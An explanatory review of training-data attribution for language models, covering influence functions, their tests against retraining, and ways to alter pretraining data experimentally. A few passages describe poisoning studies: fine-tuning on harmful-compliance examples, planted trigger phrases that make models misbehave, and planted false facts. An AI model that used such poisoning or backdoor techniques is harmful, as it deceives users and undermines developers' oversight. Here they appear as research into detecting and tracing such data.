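The formula works with any f that varies smoothly with the weights. Pass/fail accuracy on grammar tests is unsuitable because its gradient is almost always zero, so Dai and colleagues used the margin m, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. Their f is the average of −log σ(m) over the pairs, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each pair contributes to the gradient in proportion to σ(−m), which is 0.5 when the model gives both sentences equal probability and about 0.05 when m is 3. The scores therefore favour training sentences that help with pairs whose margins are low or negative.

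The function f can also measure a component inside the model. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, and treated the attention weights as fixed. Their scores therefore cannot trace how text changes an attention head. Chen and colleagues adapted the formula for that purpose by using a probe of one head as f and restricting all the gradients and the curvature to that head's weights, θ_sub:

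I(z) = −∇f_probe(θ)ᵀ Ĥ⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ), with all derivatives taken with respect to θ_sub

Ĥ⁻¹ is the EK-FAC approximation to the inverse Hessian for those weights. A positive score means that giving z more weight in training would strengthen the behaviour the probe measures.

Their induction-head probe uses sequences made by repeating a block of random tokens. At position t, let ρ(t) be the most recent earlier position with the same token. The target is the token that followed it, y_t = x_ρ(t)+1. If the sequence begins "K P Q K", for instance, the target at the second K is P. The probe is

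f_ind = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_t ⟨r_t, u(y_t)⟩

- M is the number of sequences, and the sums run over the sequences m and the positions t that have a target.
- r_t is what the head adds to the model's internal state at position t.
- u(y) is the direction in that state that raises the logit of token y.
- ⟨r_t, u(y_t)⟩ is their dot product, the amount by which the head itself directly raises the logit of the correct token.

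An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. Chen and colleagues compute one influence score for the query and key matrices jointly, because attention depends on the product of queries and keys, then add separate scores for the value matrix and the output matrix. For previous-token heads, which supply the information that induction heads need, they use a simpler probe that measures the head's average attention to the preceding position in random text. This score involves only the query and key matrices.

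A head-specific score measures only direct effects on the chosen head. If a passage helps an induction head mainly by improving the previous-token head in an earlier layer, the induction-head score would not include that effect, because the earlier head's weights are not in θ_sub. Chen and colleagues considered adding up influence along the whole path, but decided the result would be too noisy and would mix the effects on the two heads.

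The scores depend more on the kind of mechanism than on the individual head. Chen and colleagues took the 100,000 training examples that scored highest for one induction head in the smallest Pythia model and scored them again for every other head. For most non-induction heads, the scores were about a tenth as large as for the induction heads. Text that merely had large gradients everywhere would have scored high for those heads too, so the selected text seems to favour copying in general.

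Chen and colleagues report these costs for tracing a head:

| Model | GPU-hours (A100) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 11.6 |
| Pythia-31M | 14 |
| Pythia-70M | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 47.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 384 |

OLMo-2-7B has about 500 times as many parameters as Pythia-14M, but tracing took only about 33 times as long. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the number of training sequences scored for induction heads varied between about 820,000 and 1.23 million even among the Pythia models. The timings cover only the formation window, so scoring a whole pretraining corpus would take far longer.

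### What the score means when the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and that the change in the data is small. The first two assumptions usually fail for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so ∇R(θ̂) is not zero, and large networks have many directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards.

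Flat directions leave the new weights undetermined. Suppose a model fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the sum of two weights, a + b. Removing 10 lowers the best sum from 4 to 2, but a and b could split that drop in any proportion. With this flat direction, the Hessian has no inverse, so the formula can't be evaluated. Researchers therefore add a small positive number λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The formula then gives the change that keeps both weights near their old values, so a and b fall equally.

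In practice, then, researchers use (G + λI)⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what this modified formula estimates. They call it the proximal Bregman response function. Imagine taking the finished model, with weights θₛ, and training it further with three goals:

- keep its predictions on all the training data close to what they are now;
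- raise or lower the loss on example z, depending on whether z is losing or gaining weight;
- keep its weights close to θₛ.

In the notation that Grosse and colleagues use, the new weights minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ D(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θₛ, xᵢ)) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here h(θ, xᵢ) is the model's output on training input xᵢ, and D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new outputs have moved from the old ones. For a language model, the first term is equivalent to training on the same text with the model's own predicted probabilities as the correct answers. When ε is zero, the existing weights are already the best solution, even if the original training had not finished. This meets the condition the derivation needs, so the rate of change in the weights is exactly −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θₛ). The Gauss–Newton matrix and the damping are exact for this question, as *Steering by Influence* (2026)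 also explains, although they are only approximations for the original one.

This question differs from "what if the model had never seen z?" Retraining without z starts from the initial weights and can move them anywhere. The proximal response starts from the finished model, and damping holds the weights near their current values. If training stopped early, continuing it without z would also improve the model on everything else, but the proximal response excludes this improvement. Bae and colleagues see the exclusion as an advantage because the improvement has nothing to do with z. In their small language model, this improvement was the largest source of disagreement between influence estimates and retraining. Only two other differences are approximation errors: the formula treats a curved response as a straight line, and programs calculate the inverse only roughly.

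Bae and colleagues found that these two errors were small compared with the differences in the question. For five networks trained on images of handwritten digits, influence estimates correlated at 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal response, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal response rather than the effect of retraining, and that these estimates are still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the proximal response as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original formula, which performs poorly in practice.

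As λ grows, it outweighs the curvature in G, and the ranking approaches that of plain gradient similarity. A small λ makes better use of the curvature but makes the calculation less stable. Dai and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer.

Whether the proximal response is the right quantity depends on what researchers want to explain. It describes small changes around an existing model, so Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss "important nonlinear training phenomena such as the formation of complex circuits". Induction heads are one such circuit, and Chen and colleagues score them within the first 2,000 training steps, when the model is far from a minimum. The score estimates how much the partly formed head would change at that point if the model were trained on slightly more of a given text. It doesn't account for the rest of the head's formation, when other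 text might make up for whatever the researchers remove.

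## How well do influence estimates predict retraining?

A score based on the proximal response might still predict the effect of retraining well enough to be useful, even though the two quantities differ. Researchers check this by deleting data, retraining, and comparing the outcome with the prediction. Deleting one example from a large corpus usually changes the model too little to measure, so most tests delete many at once.

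### The linear datamodeling score

The most common test of this kind is the linear datamodeling score. Ilyas and Engstrom compute it as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test example, such as its loss.
3. Predict each of those outputs without training, by taking the output of the model trained on everything and subtracting the estimated contributions of the deleted examples.
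4. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the real outputs. It is 1 if the two lists have the same order and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

With the influence scores I(z) of the previous section, the prediction in step 3 is

f̂ = f(θ̂) − (1/N) Σ I(z), summed over the deleted examples z

The score is "linear" because this prediction simply adds up the effects of single examples. Researchers usually average the correlation over many test examples.

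Predictions can get a perfect linear datamodeling score and still be the wrong size. In the earlier example of the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, there are six ways to delete two of the numbers, and each shifts the mean by exactly twice the predicted amount. The score is still 1, because the predictions put the six deletions in the right order.

The test also provides little evidence about deletions that random sampling rarely produces. If a corpus contains fifty copies of a news report, a random 1% deletion will remove more than two of them only about once in seventy tries. A method could therefore score very well even if no one has checked its prediction for removing all fifty, which is the sort of deletion a targeted intervention makes.

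The amount of computation is another obstacle. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark of attribution methods for language models, note that the test takes hundreds of training runs and consider it infeasible for larger models. Many studies of language models instead use a retrieval test, which checks whether text that ought to matter for a behaviour ranks near the top. Others delete the top-ranked examples and retrain once for each method they compare.

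### Retrieval tests with poor results

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence scores did badly at retrieval. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They tried two approximations of the influence function and plain gradient similarity. For comparison, they ranked examples by representation similarity, which measures how similar the model's internal states are on two texts and doesn't use gradients.

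In the first task, 20 of the fine-tuning examples showed an assistant complying with harmful requests. Adding them to the harmless examples raised Llama 2's compliance with new harmful requests from about 0.5% to about 90%. When half of the data was harmful, the example that the gradient-based methods ranked highest was harmful in 82 to 95% of cases. When only 8% was harmful, the figure fell to between 0.1% and 7% for Llama 2 and between 10% and 21% for Mistral, compared with 8% for picking an example at random. Representation similarity ranked a harmful example highest at least 96% of the time.

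The second task was to match test questions to training examples of the same category. For Llama 2, gradient-based methods were right 98 to 99% of the time on types of arithmetic problem, but only 14 to 39% on types of sentence transformation. In the third task, Li and colleagues planted trigger phrases that made the models misbehave, then looked for the training examples containing a given trigger. The top-ranked example was correct in 72 to 82% of cases when the data contained one trigger, and in 16 to 43% when it contained five different ones.

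The paper offers three explanations:

- **Approximation error.** The Hessian of a LoRA model has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions. Damping then dominates, which leaves little more than gradient similarity. In line with this, one of the two approximations gave almost the same results as gradient similarity in most tests.
- **Uncertain convergence.** The accuracy of the scores varied from checkpoint to checkpoint, and it is hard to know when fine-tuning has converged.
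- **Weights and behaviour.** Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's weights the same distance, about 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply. Li and colleagues regard this as the most fundamental problem, because influence functions start from changes in the weights.

The third explanation is the least convincing because an influence score also depends on the direction of the shift. Two shifts of the same length can therefore have very different predicted effects.

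The tests also assume that the examples most similar to the test case are the most influential. Retraining had shown that the 20 harmful examples mattered as a group, but Li and colleagues did not delete the harmless examples ranked above them to check whether these mattered too. They did fine-tune new models on each method's top-ranked examples. The examples selected by representation similarity were better training data than those selected by the influence methods for the emotion and sentence-transformation datasets, and about equally good for arithmetic.

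### A controlled test on pretraining data

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a more careful retrieval test, this time on pretraining. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. For each of four grammatical constructions, they used a parser to find the sentences that contain it, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences. By comparing the two models, they could tell whether the first had learned the construction from those sentences.

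The four constructions were:

- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars");
- reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", but not "herself");
- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore");
- word order in questions ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?").

For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, removing sentences with negative polarity items from the training data cut accuracy on those items from 86% to 54%, where guessing would score 50%. At the two largest corpus sizes, accuracy fell to about chance or below for every construction except quantifiers after "there". Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some sentences with that construction, and it is also easy to learn.

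They then ranked about 5 million training sentences for each test item that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The ranking used the difference between a sentence's influence on the grammatical version of the item and its influence on the ungrammatical version, to cancel out whatever the two versions share. They measured success by precision at 10, the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contain the construction.

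With the largest corpus, the best method reached 86% precision for quantifiers after "there", up to 51% for questions and negative polarity items, and 30% for reflexives. K-FAC was the best of the three influence methods on all four constructions, and gradient similarity was generally the weakest. Precision for reflexives was noticeably higher in models trained on less text, but corpus size made only a modest difference for the other constructions.

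BM25, a standard search score based on shared words, was a simple baseline. It found reflexives with 100% precision and did as well as the best influence method on questions, but it did worse on the other two constructions. It did so well on reflexives because the two versions of each item differ only in a word such as "himself" or "herself", so a search for the difference finds sentences containing the right word.

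Facts were harder to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as the capital of Poland, and kept those whose two entities appear together at least ten times in the training text. Precision was at most 35% for a model trained on the openly licensed corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model's K-FAC rankings, 66% of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both.

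These figures may underrate the scores, because a sentence can help a model learn a construction without containing it. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Most top-ranked sentences without the target construction had a similar connection to it, and the deletions by Dai and colleagues show that such indirect evidence can matter. Other high rankings look more like artefacts. About 22% of the top sentences for facts had no finite verb (e.g. "Buenos Aires, October 23."), probably because scaling gradients to length 1 gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

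The factual results also rest on a weak intervention. Deleting the sentences that supported the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, and 261 of 3,221 facts went from learned to not learned. Each comparison used one seed. The full and filtered models began with the same weights but were trained on their data in independently chosen orders, so some of the 261 changes could be due to chance, with no particular sentences for an influence method to find.

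### Tests in which the scores predicted retraining

MAGIC gets far better results by working backwards through the whole training run instead of approximating the curvature around a finished model. For each step, it calculates how giving an example slightly more emphasis would have changed the weights, and how that change would have carried through later steps to the final output. The sum of these effects is the exact rate at which the output of that run changes with the emphasis on the example. The calculation doesn't require a Hessian or a model at a minimum of its training loss.

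Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with fixed seeds, deleting a random 1% of the training data. On an image classifier, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on roughly 300,000 instruction examples, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the true losses, while EK-FAC's were the wrong order of magnitude.

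MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the deletions approached 20% of the data, because it extrapolates in a straight line. It also takes three to five times as much compute as a training run for each test question. The method works only if the outcome of training changes smoothly with the weight given to each example, which is not the case for many standard training procedures. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then omit any effect of the text in those early steps, which is a drawback for studying abilities that form early.

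Jiao and colleagues used a less demanding test on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They planted false facts in a fine-tuning set of about 5,500 examples by consistently swapping one entity for another, such as Canada for Italy. They then selected held-out questions that the fine-tuned model always answered with the wrong entity. For each method, they deleted the ten top-ranked examples per entity and fine-tuned again. The table gives the share of these questions that the new model still answered with the wrong entity, so lower is better.

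| How the deleted examples were chosen | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | not tested |

LESS compares compressed gradients by cosine similarity. Both LESS and gradient cosine similarity beat BM25 on all three models. The plain dot product did worse than BM25 on both Llama models.

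The table gives an informative comparison of the methods, but it does not show how much any deletion achieved. By design, the original model gave the swapped answer to all of these questions. A retrained model would probably fail to give that answer to some of them whatever was deleted, just because it is a different model. The experiment has no random deletion to measure this effect, and its averages cover five rounds of answering questions rather than five retrainings.

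Jiao and colleagues also found that retrieval and retraining tests can rank methods differently. On an older set of true facts, BM25 placed 87% of the known supporting examples in its top 50 for Llama 3.1 8B, while LESS placed only 4%. But the model answered fewer questions correctly when retrained without LESS's ten top-ranked examples (29%) than when retrained without BM25's (39%). The two smaller models showed the same pattern.

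Wildguard, a classifier built to detect harmful content, was better than LESS at finding a few dozen unsafe conversations hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. Yet after the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest were deleted, models gave unsafe answers less often, by 2 to 22 percentage points across nine combinations of model and test. Without repeated retraining, it is hard to tell how much of the smaller gaps is noise. Still, these results suggest that a score may predict causal effects even if it is poor at retrieval.

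In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues investigated why retrieval fails. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function, so they knew exactly which documents could have taught each one. Then they varied the dataset one feature at a time. TRAK, which compares compressed gradients with a correction for curvature, found about 90% of the right documents when one document taught each fact and under 10% when fifty did. EK-FAC's rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's rate almost to zero.

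Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the way a document's score averages over its tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the rest add noise. The usual loss makes this worse. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

The gradient of the negative log-odds points in the same direction as the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, but lacks the factor (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. At p = 0.99, that factor makes the usual gradient a hundredth the size of the log-odds gradient. With the usual loss, the tokens from which the model learned a fact may therefore count for very little once it has learned the fact well. Switching to log-odds and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points,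 depending on the method.

Switching to the log-odds loss also helped in a retraining test on real facts. Yu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds, and measured how far accuracy on the facts fell. At the largest deletion size, the fall grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, it grew from 30% to 46% with both the new loss and top-token selection. Selecting the top tokens made little difference in this test, so most of the improvement came from the loss.

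### Why the results differ

MAGIC's success depends on test conditions that suit its derivative. The seed is fixed, the deletions are small and random, and the calculation follows the same run that the experiment repeats. EK-FAC and TRAK use much less information about the run and don't estimate its exact response to the deletions, so their poor scores partly reflect a mismatch between what they estimate and what the test measures.

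Details of the scoring explain some of the other differences. The 2024 study by Li and colleagues used gradient products without scaling the gradients to a common length. In the table above, the dot product and cosine similarity differ only in that scaling, which cut the remaining false answers on the largest model from 32.5% to 1.0%. Some of the failures in the 2024 study may therefore come from scores that favoured examples with large gradients, rather than from the idea of influence itself.

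The size of the task also matters. Jiao and colleagues searched a few thousand fine-tuning examples for the source of planted facts, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues searched millions of pretraining sentences for the source of facts that a model can learn from many places. Yu and colleagues found that spreading a fact over more documents was enough to make the scores worse. None of the successes involved predicting the result of pretraining a large language model again from scratch, which is what many users of influence scores most want to know.

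### Why scores for single examples do not add up

Training-data experiments nearly always change a group of examples, and the usual estimate of the group's effect is the sum of its members' scores. In the example of the mean, the formula predicts that removing 10 shifts the mean by −1.5 and removing 3 shifts it by +0.25, so the estimate for removing both is −1.25. Removing both actually leaves 1 and 2, so the mean falls from 4 to 1.5, a shift of −2.5.

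Exact scores for single examples would not solve the problem. Removing only 10 shifts the mean by −2 and removing only 3 shifts it by +0.33. These add up to −1.67, but removing both shifts the mean by −2.5. The sum is wrong because the effect of removing 3 depends on whether 10 is still there, so a single score for 3 cannot be right in both cases. The value 3 is below the original mean of 4, so removing it alone raises the mean to 4.33. Removing 10 first lowers the mean to 2, and removing 3 then lowers it to 1.5.

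Redundancy can cause much larger errors. Suppose a model's loss on a question is 4/(1 + n) when the corpus contains n copies of the answer. With fifty copies, the loss is about 0.08. The slope at that point implies that each copy lowers the loss by about 0.0015, so adding up the estimates for all fifty predicts that deleting them would raise the loss by about 0.08. Deleting them would actually raise the loss to 4, an increase about fifty times as large.

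The error is in the opposite direction when researchers add data. Two near-duplicates may each look valuable, but adding both is hardly better than adding one. A developer who picks the highest-scoring examples can easily end up with many versions of the same example.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how pairs of examples interact. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), so that removing example i moves the weights by about uᵢ/N, and let u_S be the sum of uᵢ over the group S. Their estimate of the effect of removing S is

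(1/N) ∇fᵀu_S + (1/(2N²)) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S

The first term is the usual sum. In the second term, H_f is the Hessian of f, the measured behaviour. Expanding this term gives a contribution u_aᵀH_f u_b for each pair of examples a and b. When f is a loss that curves upwards, the contribution is positive if the two examples push the model in similar directions, as near-duplicates do, and negative if they push it in opposite directions.

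In the example of the mean, if f is the loss on a test value of 2, removing 3 and 10 changes f by −1.875. The summed scores predict −2.5, and the extra term brings the prediction to about −1.72. But if f is the mean itself, H_f is zero and the estimate stays at −1.25. The method corrects for curvature in f but does not change the estimated shift in the weights.

Heo and colleagues tested their influence estimate against retraining on six combinations of dataset and small model. They used groups of similar examples, for which adding up individual influence scores tends to predict poorly. Their estimate had the highest rank correlation with the true effects in all six combinations, exceeding that of the simple sum by up to 0.67.

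They also used it to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, penalising examples that resembled those already chosen. Over seven tasks and five seeds, the resulting models averaged 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selection by ordinary influence scores. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 19% with ordinary scores and 47% with random selection.

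*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the predicted shift in the weights by accounting for the curvature lost with the deleted examples. In the example of the mean, deleting 3 and 10 halves the curvature, so the weight moves twice as far as the sum of the individual estimates predicts. The correction changes the prediction from −1.25 to −2.5, which is exactly right.

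A neural network has many weights, and the correction may differ between parts of a group. Choi and colleagues therefore divide the group into clusters with similar gradients and fit a separate multiplier for each cluster's contribution. This also helps distinguish a group that has no effect from one whose strong, opposite effects add up to nearly zero. In one group of deleted handwritten digits, the two clusters had opposite effects on the loss for several classes of digit.

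They measured accuracy with R², which penalises predictions of the wrong size as well as the wrong order. A single multiplier for the whole group improved on the plain sum in all three models. Using two clusters raised the median R² further, from 0.891 to 0.945 for a simple classifier with 30% of its data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for an image network with 1% removed. However, these tests compared the estimates with the proximal response, so they show a better approximation to that quantity but not whether predictions of retraining improve. Neither method has yet been tested on predicting the effect of deleting groups of text from a language model's pretraining corpus.

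### Using a high score

A high score makes an example a candidate for an experiment. Judging by the methods that did well above, it helps when picking candidates to scale the gradients, check that the loss does not hide the relevant tokens, and select a group rather than a single sentence. A low score is a poor reason to exclude text if the corpus may contain many similar passages, because redundancy lowers the score of each one.

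The experiment should also test whether influence scores select better sentences than a keyword search does. For a factual question, a researcher could delete 1,000 sentences with high influence scores, 1,000 that BM25 ranks highly, and 1,000 at random, retraining after each deletion. If the first two deletions harm the model's answer equally, keyword search works as well here without computing gradients.

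## How can training data be changed without changing anything else?

Every way of changing training data also changes something else. Deleting 1,000 sentences from a corpus, for example, changes which texts share a batch, how many steps training takes, or both. But researchers can choose an intervention whose side effects matter little for their question, and use a control that has the same side effects.

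### Six interventions and their side effects

Suppose a corpus contains a document about Paris as the capital of France, and researchers want to know what a model learns from it. They have six main options.

| Intervention | What the researchers do | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Take the document out | Later text moves forward, and training ends sooner or needs extra text |
| Gradient masking | Keep the document in its batch but ignore its gradient | The update depends on fewer examples |
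| Replacement | Put another document in its place | The model learns from the new document |
| Corruption | Change "Paris" to "Rome" | The model learns something false |
| Duplication | Add more copies | Training takes more steps, or other text drops out |
| Rewriting one feature | Edit only the words of interest | Anything else those words taught changes too |

Deleting training text makes the model see all later text earlier than it otherwise would. If researchers delete a tenth of the text evenly and close the gaps, the model reaches at step 900 the text it would have reached at step 1,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update and follows a fixed schedule, may differ between those two steps. Training must also stop a tenth early or continue on text that the reference model never saw.

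Chen and colleagues masked the gradients of chosen sequences in their induction-head experiments. The sequences stay in their batches, but the training program leaves out their contribution to the update. All the other text keeps its place, and the number of steps stays the same. The drawback is a smaller effective batch. If 102 of the 1,024 sequences in a batch are masked, the program can still divide the total gradient by 1,024, which makes it smaller, or divide by 922, which makes each remaining sequence count about 11% more. The update is noisier either way, so a random control should mask the same number of sequences in each batch.

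Masking only part of a document raises another problem, because the model can still read the masked words as context. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared two ways of keeping medical knowledge out of a model. In one, the model wasn't trained to predict medical tokens but still saw them when predicting later words, so it could learn something about them indirectly. In the other, a placeholder hid the medical tokens completely, which left gaps in the surrounding text. Because masking removes practice at predicting medical tokens, the model's loss on medical text is bound to look bad, so Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models exam questions and asked them for written answers.

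Replacing documents leaves the batch size and timing unchanged. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, they chose new documents of matching length from the next stretch of training, and more than 96% had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals. New text can also affect the result, so they tried replacements that expressed the same kind of relation between other pairs of names. These had a similar effect to unrelated documents, which suggests that the missing pair of names mattered more than the choice of replacement.

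Corrupting a training example removes a useful example and adds a false one. If a model trained on "Rome is the capital of France" gets the capital wrong, either change may be responsible, or both. Training a second model with the sentence deleted would help to separate these effects. Swapping pronouns to reduce gender bias, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, has the same ambiguity, since each swap removes a stereotyped pairing and adds the opposite one.

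When text is duplicated, the timing of the copies matters as well as their number. Chen and colleagues inserted extra copies of high-scoring natural text either in a concentrated burst or spread over the window in which induction heads form. The spread-out copies consistently strengthened induction heads more, perhaps because a burst disrupts the rest of training. A random control should therefore have its copies inserted at the same steps as the targeted ones. Another option is to double an example's weight in the loss, which takes no extra room in the batch.

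Rewriting gives the most precise control over content, but the new wording can introduce patterns of its own. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, kept the instructions in fine-tuning examples and rewrote the responses as refusals. They used many phrasings because a single stock refusal might have taught the model only that phrase. They also rewrote randomly chosen examples in the same way, to test whether selecting examples by influence score worked better. Rewriting worked better than deleting examples or giving them extra weight, but this does not confirm that the scores were accurate predictions, because a rewritten example has a different gradient from the one that was scored.

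Researchers also have to decide whether to match the size of changes by documents or by tokens. In one experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues, replacing documents that mentioned both halves of a fact affected 2.9% of documents and 6.1% of tokens, while one of their pronoun swaps affected 12.1% of documents but only 0.6% of tokens. The choice of unit can also distort comparisons between methods. For a set of science questions, they replaced 1,000 documents per question, chosen either by BM25 or by a neural search method. For the smaller model, the BM25 version changed 18.9% of all tokens and the neural version 10.3%, so BM25's larger effect on accuracy may be partly due to changing more text.

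### A three-stage recipe

Nadkarni and colleagues organise these decisions into a general recipe. It requires four things:

- saved checkpoints M₁, …, M_T, each with the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into updates and keeps running averages of past gradients;
- the training text, divided into stretches so that D_t is the text between checkpoints M_t−1 and M_t;
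- a set of test items, each with a correct answer;
- a metric F, such as accuracy.

The experiment then has three stages, each with a function that researchers must define:

1. **Choose test items.** The function f_sel equals 1 for an item that shows the behaviour of interest at checkpoint M_t, and 0 otherwise. To study learning, Nadkarni and colleagues chose questions that the model first answered correctly at M_t and kept answering correctly up to a set later checkpoint. This second condition excludes many lucky guesses.
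2. **Match documents to them.** The function g_match equals 1 if a document in D_t seems relevant to an item. The rule might require two names to appear together, or a search score above some threshold. A document is up for modification if it matches at least one chosen item.
3. **Modify and retrain.** The function g_int turns each matched document into a new one. Researchers restart from M_t−1 with its optimizer state, train on the modified stretch, and compare F for the resulting model with F for a model trained on the original stretch.

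Restoring the optimizer state matters because its running averages affect the size and direction of every update. If researchers restarted with empty averages, the first steps would differ from the original run even on identical text.

A small fall in accuracy could mean that the search for matching documents missed the ones that mattered. Nadkarni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge samples of the matched documents, and only 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the questions and the search method.

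The selection stage also introduces a bias. It kept only questions that the original model had just answered correctly, so that model's accuracy on them was 100%. But when Nadkarni and colleagues retrained on the unchanged text, from the same checkpoint and in the same order, accuracy on their multiple-choice questions was only 78% to 90%. They attribute the differences between identical runs to noise from spreading the computation over many GPUs. Comparing the modified run with the original model would have wrongly attributed this drop of 10 to 22 points to the change in the data. They therefore compared the modified run with new runs on the unchanged text, using three or five runs for each condition.

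The studies of simple facts also tested the model on all the facts they had not targeted. Accuracy on these facts barely changed, which is evidence that the intervention had not simply made the whole model worse.

### Training from scratch, re-running a window or continuing

Training from scratch is the only reliable way to find out whether a model could have learned something without certain text, because a checkpoint may already have learned from that text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) removed 1,000 sequences from a model's pretraining data before training. The finished model could still complete 74.4% of them word for word, presumably because overlapping text remained. An experiment on a late checkpoint could not have shown this, because the model would already have trained on the sequences. Bordt and Pawelczyk note that leaving them out for another 100 steps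 would not significantly change what it had memorised.

Re-running only a window of training takes far less compute than a full run and works well for studying how an ability forms, provided the window covers the period when it forms. Nadkarni and colleagues re-ran 500 steps of a 1-billion-parameter model and 150 steps of a 7-billion-parameter one. They chose early windows because the models learned most of their facts early in the period studied. However, an ability may survive a change to the data because of text from before the window, and one that disappears may return if training continues.

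Continuing to train a finished model is useful for studying how it gains or forgets knowledge, but cannot show how it would have developed without text it has already seen. The learning rate is usually close to zero by the end of pretraining, and raising it again can change the model regardless of what the new text contains. The control should therefore continue training on ordinary text with the same learning rate.

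Studying forgetting also requires training for a long time after the intervention. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured a model's loss on individual batches after it had trained on them. The loss reached its minimum about 25 steps later, then slowly rose. In another experiment, they added answers to test questions to the training data between roughly 30 and 60 billion tokens into a run. The model's advantage on those questions faded considerably over the next 150 billion tokens, but it was still statistically significant for answers that had appeared 144 times.

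### Ten experiments in one training run

That run took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, which is a lot of computation for a single question, so Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in it. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, of which the experiments modified 3.7 billion (1.8%). The additions included invented facts, school mathematics problems, leaked test answers and trigger phrases meant to cause bad behaviour. One experiment added noise to the model's internal representation of tokens instead of changing the text. For two of the ten, they inserted text for future research but reported no results.

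The reference model was the existing OLMo-2-1B, which had the same design, initial weights and training batches as the new model. Its original run was much longer, and its learning rate was still high at the step where the new run ended. To make the comparison fair, the researchers took its checkpoint at step 90,000 and lowered the learning rate to zero over the next 10,000 steps, as they did in the new run. The two models had almost the same loss on held-out text (2.609 for the reference model and 2.610 for the new one). On 10,000 benchmark questions that had not been leaked, their accuracies were 55.5% and 55.2%, respectively.

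Some experiments did not need a second model. To measure the effect of leaked answers, Bordt and Pawelczyk compared the same model's accuracy on leaked and held-out questions. Accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher for questions repeated four times and 19 points higher for those repeated 144 times. This design depends on the groups of questions being equally difficult. In the forgetting experiment, the effect remained significant for the least and most repeated questions but not for those in between. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect this reflects differences between the groups.

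Experiments can validly share a training run only if they do not interfere with each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if each one's outcome, such as accuracy on the invented facts, has the same distribution whether it runs alone or with any combination of the others. Checking this directly would be impractical, because ten experiments have 1,024 possible combinations, including the run with none.

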